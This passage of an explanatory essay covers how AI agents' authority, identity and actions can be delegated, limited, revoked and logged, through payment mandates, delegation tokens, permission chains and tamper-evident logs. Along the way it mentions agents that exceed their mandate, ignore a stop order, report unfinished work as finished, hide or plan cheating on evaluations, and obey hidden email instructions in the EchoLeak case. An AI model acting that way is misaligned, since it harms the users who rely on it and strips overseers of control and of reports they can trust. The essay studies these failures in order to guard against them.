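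AP2's current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has two kinds of signed record. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent buys and goes to the merchant. A Payment Mandate covers the amount, the payee and the means of payment. It goes to the merchant's payment processor, the card network and the "credential provider" (the company that supplies the payment details, such as a bank or wallet service). The card issuer may also receive it when deciding whether to approve the charge.

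If the user is present, the merchant first signs the final basket. A screen then shows the user the basket and the payment. This screen must run on ordinary code, not a language model. The user confirms with a fingerprint or similar check and signs both mandates. The merchant then verifies that the basket the user approved is identical to the one it offered.

If the user will be away, the agent must first repeat back its understanding of her request. She then signs an "open" mandate, which contains conditions instead of a final basket. It names the agent's cryptographic key so that another program cannot use it. When the agent finds a match, it signs a "closed" mandate for that purchase and submits both mandates. The merchant checks the items against her conditions, while the credential provider and, where relevant, the network check the payment. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*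 gives an example in which the open mandate allows one pair of limited-edition gold sneakers from one named shop and expires after an hour. The agent's final basket in that example comes to $199.

If Maya's open Payment Mandate set a $600 maximum, the credential provider would have to refuse the $840 charge, regardless of what the model had misread or forgotten. Other parts of her request fit the protocol less well. AP2's standard condition for goods lists acceptable items by identifier, so it cannot express "a suitable flight". Developers can define new conditions, and an unsure merchant can require the user to come back and confirm. The standard conditions do not test whether the program passed over a cheaper fare or whether its provider took a commission. The protocol does not cover cancelling the colleague's seat, because no payment was involved.

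AP2 also relies on the agent to follow the rule that it must not present another open mandate until it has received a rejection for the previous one. Otherwise, the agent could approve several purchases on one permission. Yet the specification also tells designers to treat the agent as a potential attacker. A merchant presumably cannot see whether the agent has shown the same mandate to another shop, but the credential provider is better placed to notice because it handles each payment.

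### A valid charge for the wrong task

*Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, Fortune, August 2026) describes a hypothetical dispute over a shirt. A user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent orders one. The retailer's records show an order through the user's account, the agent provider's show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service's show the charge. All three may be accurate, but none connects the charge to the task the user set.

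This can happen because many services accept an access token, which is data showing that a user has let an application into her account. The user may have approved it weeks earlier for purchases in general. The restriction on today's task exists only in the provider's system, so the retailer sees a usable token and completes the sale. As the law firm FBT Gibbons writes in *The Authority Problem*, "An authenticated transaction is not necessarily an authorized one". Luitel wants the provider to bind the account, agent and task together in a signed record and the retailer to check the proposed purchase against it. The companies involved would also keep a common reference number for the task.

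The article's headline also calls Google "no help" when an agent buys something the user did not approve. That is stronger than Luitel's argument, since Luitel accepts that AP2 meets some of these requirements. A user who only wanted a search would not have signed a purchase mandate, so a shop that required one would refuse the order. The order would still go through at a shop that accepts a saved card and an ordinary access token. The user's protection therefore depends on how many sellers require mandates.

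A mandate that exists but is wrong is a harder problem. The agent drafts the mandate, and AP2 does not cover how the agent works out what the user wants. Maya's agent could mistakenly set a $900 limit, and she could approve it with her fingerprint while boarding a train. Every check would succeed, and the seller would hold her signature as evidence that she had agreed. AP2 also does not specify who bears the loss or how long companies must keep the records.

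### Matching authority to the task

How much authority to give an agent depends on what could go wrong. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, lists eleven characteristics of a task. Criticality, reversibility and verifiability matter most in setting an agent's authority. Criticality is how serious failure would be. Reversibility is how far someone can undo the effects, which is easy with a draft email and usually impossible once it is sent. Verifiability is how easily someone can check the result. A computer can test code automatically, but judging open-ended research takes an expert's time.

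Under one proposal, an agent could hold standing permissions for routine work with low stakes and easily reversible effects. For serious tasks, it would receive permission only when needed, only for the task at hand and only until that task ends, with human approval where appropriate. Permissions should specify operations as well as tools, for instance letting an agent read certain rows of a database but not alter them. If nobody can readily check a result, the system should split the task into smaller pieces until somebody can.

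Maya's program could search fares under a standing permission, since a bad search would do her little harm. Buying a non-refundable ticket would need fresh permission, but buying a refundable one might not. The program uses the same tool to buy both, so the system has to check the fare as well as the tool. Cancelling the colleague's seat would be easy to misclassify as low-risk because it costs Maya nothing and takes one click. But the airline may sell the seat to someone else within minutes, and that would hurt the colleague, who did not set the program's limits.

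Tomašev and colleagues would also let an agent earn wider authority. A new agent would face spending caps and compulsory oversight, which would loosen as it built up a good record. They recognise that an agent could inflate its record by accepting only simple, low-risk work. Rabanser and colleagues' findings also suggest caution, since an agent that succeeds under familiar conditions may fail when someone merely rewords the request. The framework is a proposal, and Tomašev and colleagues accept that for small, safe tasks the overhead of negotiation and checking could exceed the task's value.

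### Withdrawing authority

In agency law, a principal can revoke a legal agent's authority at any time, with a few exceptions, and the revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it. But even after revocation, under the American Law Institute's text, apparent authority lasts as long as a third party can reasonably believe that the agent still has permission. So Maya might delete the program from her phone and still have to deal with a seller who had no way of knowing she had done so. Authority can also end without any message, once circumstances change so much that the agent should realise the principal would no longer agree. If organisers cancel the conference that Maya was flying to, a human agent would probably stop and ask her, but a program would have to detect the cancellation and connect it to the booking.

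An expiry date is the simplest protection because it works even if the user forgets about the agent. AP2 recommends the shortest period that lets the agent finish its task. This was an hour for the sneakers, but the protocol's examples also include buying shoes when the price drops below $100 and buying concert tickets as soon as they become available. Either could take months, and the permission would have to stay valid the whole time.

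Withdrawing an agent's authority immediately requires the services that accept its credentials to stop accepting them. A message telling the model to stop works only if the model obeys, and Yue's agent did not. If she had been able to cancel the agent's access at her mail provider, the next deletion should have failed whether or not the agent obeyed her. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic circuit breakers that cancel an agent's active credentials when its reputation suddenly drops or a monitoring system detects suspicious behaviour. The circuit breakers would also cancel the credentials of any other agents working on the task.

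Actions already under way are harder to stop. As Zhou and Zhang explain, withdrawing access to a data source blocks future reading but does not erase what the agent has already copied. Once the agent has submitted an order, only the seller can stop it. Information that has reached its recipient cannot be recalled. The most awkward case is an order that times out just before the user withdraws permission. Withdrawal prevents a second attempt, but nobody yet knows whether the first one succeeded. Zhou and Zhang propose that the system record the order as unresolved and continue to count it against the user's limit until the seller confirms what happened.

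### Narrow authority and useful agents

Each limit makes an agent safer partly by making it less able to finish the job. An agent allowed to buy only one listed flight from one airline can do little harm, but Maya would have to find the flight herself. An agent allowed to "arrange the trip" saves her that work, but she bears the risk of what it arranges. The August article from Mondaq says courts are unlikely to cancel a business's contract just because no human reviewed it, so a vague instruction can commit the business to a great deal.

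Researchers working on access control have recently tried to reduce this conflict by granting authority in stages. Zhou and Zhang suggest letting the agent explore with limited access first, since choosing a plan often takes less access than carrying it out. The agent looks for a plan within its existing permissions and requests anything more separately. It should explain what the extra access would allow and whether a less intrusive alternative exists. The user can approve several related steps at once, as long as they stay within the decision she made. This avoids interrupting her for each click, but designers still have to decide which actions warrant an interruption.

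Other systems learn a user's preferences or let her set reusable rules to allow, refuse or ask about particular consequences. Either approach could mean far fewer questions. But a prediction that Maya would agree is weaker evidence than her agreement, especially for an expensive or irreversible act. Zhou and Zhang still list it as an open challenge to find workable plans that require limited access and little user effort. They want tests to measure the unauthorised acts that a system leaves possible as well as those an agent commits, since an agent with excessive permissions may commit none during a test.

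Staged permission would have given Maya a chance to refuse the $840 fare, provided that the request did not mislead her. The program requesting the extra $240 also tells her whether she has an alternative. If it reports that nothing suitable is available for $600, she may well agree, and her approval would authorise an otherwise unauthorised purchase.

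## Showing which agent acted, and for whom

A limit on Maya's program works only if the airline can tell the program apart from Maya, which it can't do if she gave the program her airline password. The airline's log correctly shows that Maya's account cancelled the colleague's seat, but not whether Maya or the program did it. Maya could not prove that the program was responsible, and if she had cancelled the seat herself and blamed the program, the colleague could not disprove her claim.

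*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains widely used login standards, calls this a "black hole for accountability and forensics". The practice is common. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures in which only 21.9% of organisations give their agents their own identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are in effect long-lived passwords for software. When several agents share a key, the log may not even identify a single user.

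### What OAuth assumes

OAuth is the standard way to give an application limited access to an account without handing over the password. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a calendar service that needs to read a traveller's itinerary from an airline. The traveller logs in with the airline and approves the request, and the calendar service receives an access token that only lets it read the itinerary. A companion standard, OpenID Connect, adds an ID token, a signed statement of who the user is. An "OpenID provider" with which the user already has an account, such as Google, issues this token.

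According to Otsuka and colleagues, OAuth assumes that a person is present to consent and that one application calls one service. But agents often act hours after the user has left and call several services in one task. Developers then tend to let the agent reuse the user's own token or give it a broad permanent key. Either way, the log no longer distinguishes the agent from the user, as it could have with OAuth.

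OAuth gives each application a client ID, but the ID may reveal little. The Model Context Protocol, a popular standard for connecting models to tools, has allowed any application to register itself and receive credentials. South objects that this produces large numbers of clients with no link to a developer or organisation.

OAuth works well enough inside one company, where the same identity system covers the employee, the assistant and the customer database that the assistant queries. It runs into problems when an agent uses another organisation's systems or works for several people at once. The problems are worse with agents that click through websites in the user's own browser, because these agents bypass the controls built into APIs, and the airline sees only Maya's browser.

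### Three tokens for one booking

South and colleagues extend OAuth and OpenID Connect. Maya first logs in with her OpenID provider and registers the program there, though the program's provider could complete the registration in the background. The program then sends three tokens to the airline.

The *user ID token* is the ordinary OpenID Connect token, which identifies Maya. The *agent ID token* identifies the program and can also describe its abilities and limits. South and colleagues give the example of a doctor's text-only agent that logs in to a medical portal with basic credentials. The portal opens the whole patient record, including a specialist's video assessment that the agent can't process. The agent notes that it did not use all the information, but the doctor overlooks the note, and the diagnosis may be wrong. If an agent ID token had disclosed the limitation, the portal could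 have requested that a person review the video.

The *delegation token* connects the other two. Maya signs it, and it refers to both, for instance by a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the original. This stops anyone from attaching her permission to a different program. The token also states what the program may do, when the permission expires and where a service can check whether she has withdrawn it. Her signature is useful evidence because the provider should not be able to produce it alone. But in practice software would probably hold her signing key, so whoever ran that software might be able to sign for her.

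A lighter method, which the OpenID Foundation calls an on-behalf-of flow, needs only one token at the airline. The agent presents its own credential and Maya's token to the server that issues tokens, and receives a new one with separate entries for the user ("sub", for subject) and the agent ("act", for actor). A simplified version for Maya's trip might look like this:

```
{
  "iss":   "mayas-login-provider",
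  "sub":   "maya",
  "act":   { "sub": "travel-program-4417" },
  "aud":   "airline-booking-service",
  "scope": "flights:search bookings:create",
  "max_total_usd": 600,
  "exp":   "Friday 18:00",
  "jti":   "task-83120"
}
```

The first line identifies the issuer. The "aud" entry names the only service that should accept the token, "exp" is the expiry time, and "jti" is a reference number. A real token would give the time as a number and carry the issuer's signature.

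With this token, the airline should refuse to cancel the colleague's seat, because the scope covers searching and creating bookings but not cancelling them. It would refuse the $840 ticket only if its software supported the spending-limit field, which I invented for this example. The airline's log could now record both Maya and the program. Older systems often can't read such tokens, however, and South describes gateways that exchange them for a plain API key. Behind the gateway, the distinction between user and agent would again be lost unless the gateway kept its own log.

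A correctly identified agent can still act outside its mandate, but the airline can see from the token whose agent it was, and any later inquiry has to start with that information.

### Credentials that the agent carries

OpenID Connect generally depends on a central provider to issue and validate tokens. A verifiable credential is a signed statement that its holder keeps in a digital wallet and presents directly to whoever needs it. Maya's employer could issue the program a credential stating that it may book travel for staff, and the airline could check the employer's signature without going through an OpenID provider. The holder can also disclose only part of a credential, so the airline might learn that the program is acting for an authorised traveller without learning her job title or department.

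South and colleagues note that OpenID Connect already has well-tested software for renewing tokens, revoking them and restricting where they work. The drawback of credential systems is that they have to build much of this again. Revocation matters most to Maya, because an airline that checked only the signature would still accept a credential she had withdrawn an hour earlier. South and colleagues expect mixed systems, such as an agent ID token with a verifiable credential inside it.

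Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, make a stronger case against central registration. A central register needs an operator that everyone trusts and an agent that stays in one place, but people can copy and retire agents within seconds on platforms that do not trust each other. Ramil and colleagues would give each agent a decentralised identifier derived from a cryptographic key. Whoever holds the private key can prove control of the identifier without asking a registrar.

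This removes a gatekeeper, but it also lets anyone create identifiers. Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can register valid ones at negligible cost. Because an identifier alone can be traced only to a key, their framework needs a separate delegation layer to bind each agent to a responsible human.

### When one agent engages another

Suppose Maya's program (A) engages another company's fare-specialist agent (B), which engages a third agent (C) to hold a seat. The airline deals only with C, which Maya has never heard of.

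The governing principle is *attenuation*, which means that each step may narrow the permissions it passes on but never widen them. If *P* stands for the permissions each party holds, then

*P*(C) ⊆ *P*(B) ⊆ *P*(A) ⊆ *P*(Maya)

A might have permission to make one booking for up to $600. It could then allow B to book only one particular route, and B could allow C only to hold a single seat for an hour. Neither B nor C could cancel the colleague's seat on Maya's authority, because A never had that permission to pass on.

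To check this, the airline needs evidence for every link. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes that each link should record who issued it, who delegated, who received the permission, when, and what the permission covers. It is a single-author proposal, not an adopted standard. The airline confirms that it trusts every issuer, that the links are in chronological order, and that the recipient at each step is the delegator at the next. It also checks that the permissions never grow from one step to the next, and it can reject a chain that it considers too long.

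The proposal is weaker on what agents must include. Its list of claims requires only the latest delegator, who in C's token would be B, not Maya. The list makes the full chain optional, although the delegation procedure does add each step to the chain. The proposal also allows steps that nobody has signed individually. If only the last issuer signs, the airline has to trust that issuer's account of all the earlier steps.

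In a more secure chain, each delegator would sign its own link. Maya would sign the link to A, A the link to B, and B the link to C. Each signature would cover the recipient's key, the permissions, the expiry time and a fingerprint of the previous link. C would then sign its request. AIMS, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, requires a new signature of this kind for each request, covering the request's details and time. A thief who copied C's token could not use it without C's private key.

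South and colleagues add a record that is sent back up the chain. In their example, a project-management agent sends an accounting agent a plain-English request for financial data. The accounting agent replies with the exact permission it understood, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, and the user or the first agent approves it. This would expose a misunderstanding before the accounting agent opened any data.

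Otsuka and colleagues surveyed the field in April 2026 and found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain trace authority back to the original person. They say this is because no widely deployed token format carries a chain that a service can verify cryptographically, and because services have no common vocabulary for permissions. If the airline calls a permission "bookings:create" and B's company calls it "trip.manage", software can't tell whether one is narrower than the other. A service in another organisation may also have no reason to trust the issuer of the earlier links. South had identified much the same gap six months earlier.

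### Standards under way

In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity for software and AI agents. It covers five areas: authenticating agents, authorising their requests without assuming anything inside a network is trustworthy, preventing parties from later denying what they did, controlling prompt injection, and governance. Otsuka and colleagues considered its direction sound but noted that it gave no guidance on implementation. That same month, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation began an initiative to develop standards that would let different companies' agents work together.

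The IETF's AIMS draft is more detailed. It would bind each agent's credential to the person or organisation that owns the agent, and it combines existing standards that the payments company Block already runs in production. But AIMS was an individual submission, and in April its security considerations section still read "TODO Security". Block's use of the standards shows that they can work inside one company, which is easier than getting two companies to accept each other's agents.

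The OpenID Foundation's work includes the on-behalf-of flow and a method for getting consent when the user is away. In this method, the agent asks the identity provider for permission, and the provider sends an approval request to the user's phone. South recommends it for sensitive actions, while Otsuka and colleagues doubt that it can keep up with the number of requests agents make. These views are compatible, since South also expects users to approve requests by reflex once they face thousands of them.

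Microsoft, Okta and other companies already sell identity systems for agents, though there is no agreement yet on a common approach. South warns that these systems work poorly with one another. An agent that works across several systems might need a separate identity in each, and somebody would have to match those identities to follow a single task.

### Counting agents that can be copied

When the actor is software, it is unclear what the "act" entry should refer to. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the model, which many customers share; the configured agent, with its instructions and tools; the running process; and the permission a user has delegated. If Maya's program crashes and restarts, only the process is new. If its provider installs a different model, the part that chooses flights changes, but the program's name and permission stay the same. If the program launches ten copies to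 search ten airlines, all ten may present the same token. Binding the token to a private key does not distinguish the copies if they all have the key, and Otsuka and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee an instance is unique without tying it to particular hardware.

One way to identify an agent is by its behaviour. Ramil and colleagues propose combining a fingerprint of the model with measurements of its performance over time, so that others could detect a secret change of model. Otsuka and colleagues reject behaviour as a sign of identity because an agent can act differently each time it receives the same prompt. Measurements over many tasks may vary less than single acts, but they would come too late for someone deciding whether to accept a single booking from an agent.

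*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses a story set in 2030 to show how hard it can be to tell which agent acted. A user lets an AI assistant speed up their home internet connection. The assistant creates seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a cluster of small open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI reports that the home network has been using a defence contractor's connection. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the routing.

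Arbel and colleagues argue that the law needs two kinds of identity. *Thin* identity connects each act to a responsible human. *Thick* identity identifies an AI agent as a lasting unit with coherent goals, so that the law can reward or penalise the agent itself. Thin identity would cover most of what Maya and her colleague need. It makes little difference to the colleague which of ten copies cancelled the seat, provided all ten can be traced to Maya and the provider, but an investigator looking for the fault would still want to know.

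The case for thick identity rests on situations where holding humans to account achieves little. The owner may be bankrupt or abroad, or may have had no way to prevent the harm. Arbel and colleagues compare holding only humans to account with a legal system that could punish an employer for an employee's violent crime but never the employee. They also imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, in a world where Anna always takes the blame for what Betty does. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna gives Betty no reason to behave. A penalty aimed at the wrong group of programs would fail for the same reason.

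This assumes that penalties can influence software. Kolt doubts that they can, as do Cheong and colleagues. Arbel and colleagues reply that agents already adjust to costs and obstacles, and they have built a public simulation in which language models change their behaviour as the legal payoffs change. The simulation is some evidence that models can take a described penalty into account, but much weaker evidence that a fine would deter an agent during a real task, when it might not know about the fine or might have lost track of it.

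### A company for agents to act through

Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp" (algorithmic corporation), a corporation owned by people and run by AI agents. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and its owners would have to disclose their identities. An AI manager would hold the master key and issue limited tokens to other agents. One token might let an agent inspect network settings but not change them, and another might let an agent spend up to $100. A bank would check only that the token was valid and covered the request, so it wouldn't need to know whether it was dealing with the same agent as the day before.

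Anything an agent did with the A-corp's credentials would legally be the A-corp's act. The A-corp could not argue that a subagent had exceeded its authority. If Maya's program worked this way, the seller would know which entity had bought the $840 ticket, however many copies had taken part.

For thick identity, Arbel and colleagues rely on incentives. Agents need money and computing power to pursue any goal, so an AI manager would share control only with agents whose goals matched its own. A-corps that chose badly would lose their resources and fail. Those that survived would behave like coherent actors and avoid causing harm for which they might have to pay damages. Nobody has yet tried this kind of company, and the prediction depends on agents having steadier goals than Rabanser and colleagues' reliability results suggest they have.

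The legal scholar Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning businesses run by algorithms, reasoning that they would mostly be useful for crime. Such businesses might move to whichever country regulated them least, but Arbel and colleagues think governments could prevent this by controlling access to American markets and to computing power. They also accept that voluntary adoption would not be enough, which matters because an agent using Maya's stolen password would never present an A-corp's credentials.

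Another difficulty is that the proposal would normally limit owners' losses to their stake, so an A-corp holding $600 could do far more damage than it could pay for. Arbel and colleagues answer that courts can already reach the owners of a company that has too little capital or serves as a cover for fraud. That would hardly help the colleague, since a lawsuit would cost more than the seat. An owner might also create a new A-corp for every task. Registration fees and capital requirements would discourage this, but fees and requirements high enough to stop a determined evader might also deter ordinary users.

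Arbel and colleagues also consider the objections that A-corps treat software too much like a person and could help AI systems accumulate power. The second objection is hard to separate from the proposal, because an A-corp obeys the law to protect its assets, and the more it has, the less any one fine will matter to it. The thin half of the scheme, with a disclosed owner and a signed chain of tokens, does not carry this risk, because the owner could be an ordinary company or a person and no AI system would have to manage anything.

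### Who may link an agent to a person

A trail that connects every act to a person also reveals what that person does. South and colleagues warn that an OpenID provider handling each of an agent's logins could track the agent across services. Maya's provider might learn about her flights, her medical appointments and her bank. Nagabhushanaradhya notes that chains of delegation can also expose how an organisation works. The A-corp would reveal the most, because it would show the same permanent number in every transaction, and businesses that compared their records could reconstruct what its owner had been doing.

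Short-lived credentials avoid much of this. If the program received a new identifier for every task, the airline and the hotel could not match their records by identifier. But then nobody could notice that one program had cancelled strangers' seats at five airlines, and a careful program could not build the good record that would earn it wider authority under Tomašev and colleagues' proposal.

OpenID Connect already supports a compromise called *pairwise pseudonyms*, in which the provider gives each service a different but lasting identifier for the same agent. The airline can recognise Maya's program when it returns, while the hotel sees a different identifier. The provider can still link the two, so Maya's privacy depends on what records it keeps and who can demand them. South and colleagues also suggest separate credentials for work and private life, which would stop a service from accepting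 her work assistant for a personal errand.

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method that lets an agent show that it holds a valid credential without revealing the credential. It can also prevent services from linking one use of the credential to the next. If nobody could reverse this, the colleague would learn that some authorised person's program had cancelled the seat, but could not find out whose. Accountability therefore requires that somebody be able to trace the proof back to that person.

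The airline does not need Maya's name for that. It could keep the pseudonym and give the colleague a reference number, and the OpenID provider could forward a complaint to Maya without identifying her. The provider might disclose her name only to a court or regulator. A token format can allow this, but the law would have to determine who may ask for the name and on what evidence.

None of this helps identify people who run an agent without a credential, as the untraceable operator in Nguyen and colleagues' OpenClaw case did. A website could refuse such agents, but an agent working through a browser can look like an ordinary visitor. To keep it out, the site might have to ask every visitor to prove they are human, and people who have never used an agent would then lose some anonymity.

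## Recording and explaining what the agent did

A good token lets the airline establish that Maya's program cancelled the colleague's seat, but not why. It also doesn't show whether the program chose the $840 ticket because the commission influenced its choice, because it misread Maya's limit, or because it never found the $600 flight. Telling these explanations apart requires evidence that somebody stored at the time.

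Most agent software keeps some kind of log, but according to Cheong and colleagues, developers design these logs for debugging, and the logs fall well short of what is needed in a legal dispute. Shi and DiFranzo give the example of a tool history that shows an agent sent a message, but not which request authorised the recipient, whether the message contained private data or who could retract it.

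### The entries for one purchase

An action record should connect an act to the authority behind it and to its effect. For Maya's ticket it might contain these invented entries, which reuse the reference number from her token:

| Part of the record | Entry for the $840 ticket | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared identifier | task-83120, action 4 | Do the provider, the seller and the card issuer mean the same purchase? |
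| Instruction | Monday 9:02, "Book me a flight for at most $600" | What did Maya ask for? |
| Mandate | One new booking, up to $600 in total, no changes to existing bookings | What did the program have permission to do? |
| Versions | Model 5.2, provider's instructions 31, ranking rules 8 | Which software made the choice, and had anyone just changed it? |
| Data seen | 14 offers, including a suitable one at $600 | Could the program have bought the cheaper flight? |
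| Approval | None requested | Did Maya agree to the higher price? |
| Tool call | 9:06, buy offer 11, $840, non-refundable | What did the program actually do? |
| Result | Seller confirmed the order and charged $840 | Did the purchase take effect? |

If the mandate entry gave a limit of $900, the error would have happened when the program turned Maya's sentence into a rule. If the $600 flight were missing from the offers, the search would have failed. The entries above rule out both, so the fault must lie in how the program chose between offers. It could have ranked sellers by commission or lost track of the limit.

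The version numbers help with that last question. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends recording the exact model and system version, along with settings such as the random seed, so that investigators can rerun an incident. Because an agent can respond differently to the same input, an investigator would need to repeat Maya's search many times, both with and without the commission. If the program picked the $840 ticket mostly when the seller paid the commission, the commission would be the likely cause.

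The cancelled seat needs its own entries under the same task number. Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep the state of a tool before, during and after the agent uses it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Here the entries would show that the colleague held the seat before the program's request and had lost it afterwards. Without them, the airline may find only that the seat is empty.

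### Making changes to the log detectable

The provider normally keeps the log, and in this dispute the provider is also under suspicion. It could edit the list of offers after Maya complains. Shi and DiFranzo call for records that reveal tampering, and a common way to achieve this is a hash chain. Each entry stores the hash of the entry before it, and its own hash covers both its content and that stored value:

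*hash of entry n* = *H*(*content of entry n*, *hash of entry n − 1*)

Real systems use a hash function *H* such as SHA-256, but a toy function can show the mechanism. It multiplies the previous hash by 10, adds the dollar figure in the new entry, divides by 97 and keeps the remainder. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash.

| Entry | Dollar figure | Previous hash, stored in the entry | Calculation | Hash of this entry |
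|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| 1. Maya's limit | 600 | 0 | 600 = 6 × 97 + 18 | 18 |
| 2. Cheapest suitable offer | 600 | 18 | 180 + 600 = 8 × 97 + 4 | 4 |
| 3. Ticket bought | 840 | 4 | 40 + 840 = 9 × 97 + 7 | 7 |

Suppose the provider changes entry 2 to $790 to make it look as if nothing was available within Maya's limit. The hash of entry 2 becomes 0, because 180 + 790 is 10 × 97. Entry 3 still stores the original hash, 4, so anyone who redoes the arithmetic will find the mismatch. Deleting entry 2 also breaks the chain, because entry 3 would then follow an entry whose hash is 18.

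The toy function is easy to cheat because changing the offer to $697 would leave the hash at 4. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find a different entry with the same hash.

Even with a stronger function, the provider can change an entry and rewrite everything after it. After altering entry 2, it can store 0 in entry 3 and recalculate that entry's hash as 64. The new chain is consistent, and only someone who kept the original final hash of 7 can show that it is false. The provider therefore has to send its latest hash regularly to an outsider, such as an auditor, who needs only the hash and not Maya's data. With this copy, the auditor can also detect whether the provider has cut entries off the end, which would leave a shorter but valid chain. The auditor can't use the copy to detect changes made before receiving it.

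A hash chain also cannot reveal an act that nobody logged. If the program cancelled the seat through a browser window that the harness did not monitor, the chain would be intact but contain no record of the cancellation. The chain cannot reveal entries that were false when they were written, either. If the provider falsely recorded at 9:05 that the search found no $600 flight, the chain would still be intact. Even the version entry depends on the provider's honesty. Otsuka and colleagues point out that a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model, gives no cryptographic guarantee that the model in use is the one described.

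Records kept by other parties are the best check on such entries. The seller may have its own list of the offers it returned, and the airline should have logged the cancellation. If Maya signed her mandate with a key that the provider does not control, the provider cannot secretly raise her limit to $900.

### The agent's own explanation

If Maya asked the program why it bought the ticket, it would probably give a fluent answer, but the model would be producing new text after the event. The agents in Shapira and colleagues' laboratory sometimes reported unfinished work as finished. Cheong and colleagues trace such errors partly to agents' poor tracking of their own state. For example, an agent may fail to distinguish what it has told someone from what it has only computed. The harness should therefore write the tool-call and result entries itself rather than ask the model to summarise what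 it did.

The harness has no access to the model's reasons. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act, but this may not explain why they acted. In a 2023 experiment by Turpin and colleagues, which Cheong and colleagues describe, features of the prompt influenced the models' answers, such as the position of the correct option in earlier examples. The models never mentioned these features and wrote plausible justifications instead. A seller's commission could influence an agent's choice of flight in the same way.

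The experiment used models that are now old, so it does not show how often current agents do this. But the concern remains, and Barez and colleagues argued in 2025 that a chain of thought should not count as an explanation of how a model works, because the model may rely on shortcuts that never appear in the text.

Written reasoning can still be useful evidence. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought revealed a plan to cheat on an evaluation by skipping tests of its code. The study also found that penalising models for thinking about cheating could teach them to hide it. If a provider trained its program never to mention commissions, the program might likewise keep favouring them without writing about it.

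An investigator should therefore give more weight to an incriminating passage than to an innocent one. If the program wrote "choose the partner seller", the investigator has good reason to examine the ranking rules. If it wrote only about convenient departure times, the commission may still have caused the choice.

Telling the model to keep better notes may not help much. Cheong and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kwon and colleagues in which reasoning models scored below 25% at following instructions about their reasoning. In September 2026 OpenAI said the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, had become harder to monitor. If this continues with later models, investigators will depend more on the other entries and on reruns.

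### What incident investigators need

Public databases of AI incidents mostly draw on news reports and voluntary submissions, which rarely include prompts or tool logs. Ezell and colleagues therefore start with the possible causes of an incident and work out what evidence would identify them. They borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, where a pilot's mistake may itself result from poor supervision or company practice.

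Their framework has three groups of causes:

- **System factors** come from how companies built the agent, including its training, standing instructions and harness. A hidden instruction to prefer partner sellers would belong here.
- **Contextual factors** come from the task and its surroundings. A seller's page might have displayed the fare before fees, for instance.
- **Cognitive errors** are observable failures to notice, understand, decide or carry out something, such as overlooking the words "at most". Ezell and colleagues use the term without assuming that agents think as people do.

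One incident can have causes in all three groups, and each needs a different fix. If the provider fixed only the overlooked limit, its program could still steer customers towards partner sellers whenever both fares were below $600.

To test these possibilities, investigators need activity logs, information about the tools, and documentation of the system or access to it. Ezell and colleagues propose that every incident report identify the model version and tools and include a redacted log. Companies would retain the complete inputs and outputs of each component and a history of changes to the model and harness, and release them on request. In a severe case, investigators might also need the harness code or access to the model's internal workings.

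EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how access to an agent's records would help outsiders investigate its failures. Researchers found that an attacker could make Copilot disclose confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions, without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after they reported it. Outsiders cannot tell from the public information whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for a legitimate request or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway. They also cannot properly judge the fix, because they lack the reasoning traces and the documentation of Microsoft's defences before and after it.

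Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that their proposal would mostly depend on companies cooperating voluntarily, and that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse the evidence. For cognitive errors, the framework relies heavily on reasoning traces, which they accept may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

### One record for several readers

Few people could use the complete log of Maya's booking, and most should not see all of it. Shi and DiFranzo propose deriving several views from one record. Maya needs to know what the program bought, at what price and whether she can still cancel. Her colleague should not see Maya's budget and needs only the cancellation, the program's claimed authority for it, the company responsible and a way to get the seat back.

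The provider's operators need current warnings so they can intervene, while its developers need the detailed sequence of steps and errors. An auditor would look at software versions, permissions, approvals and any checks that someone overrode. Each view has to include the same action identifier so the auditor can compare what the provider told Maya with the underlying event.

That works inside one company, but the evidence about Maya's trip is spread across several. The provider has her instruction and the list of offers, the seller has the order and the commission, and the airline has the cancellation. As with the shirt in Luitel's example, each record may be accurate but not linked to the others. The provider may call the purchase task-83120 while the seller knows it only by an order number. Unless one of them stored both numbers, somebody has to match the records by time and amount.

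Account names are a poor way to identify agents because many agents use shared keys or an employee's login. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of business systems that found 144 non-human identities, such as software accounts, for every human one. Existing protocols also carry only part of the necessary information. Google's A2A, a standard for communication between agents, supports signatures that reveal changes to signed data but leaves authorisation to other protocols.

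A shared log format would help, and Cheong and colleagues suggest building on OpenTelemetry, an existing standard for collecting data about how software runs. Developers can use it to log tool calls and reasoning steps. But a company may refuse to share its logs. Ezell and colleagues note that no dedicated, secure system exists for exchanging sensitive incident data, and that developers have little incentive to publish some of their findings.

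Luitel proposes a common reference number, which would at least let each company find its own part of the record, but an agent filling in an ordinary web form may have nowhere to put the number.

### The EU's logging duties

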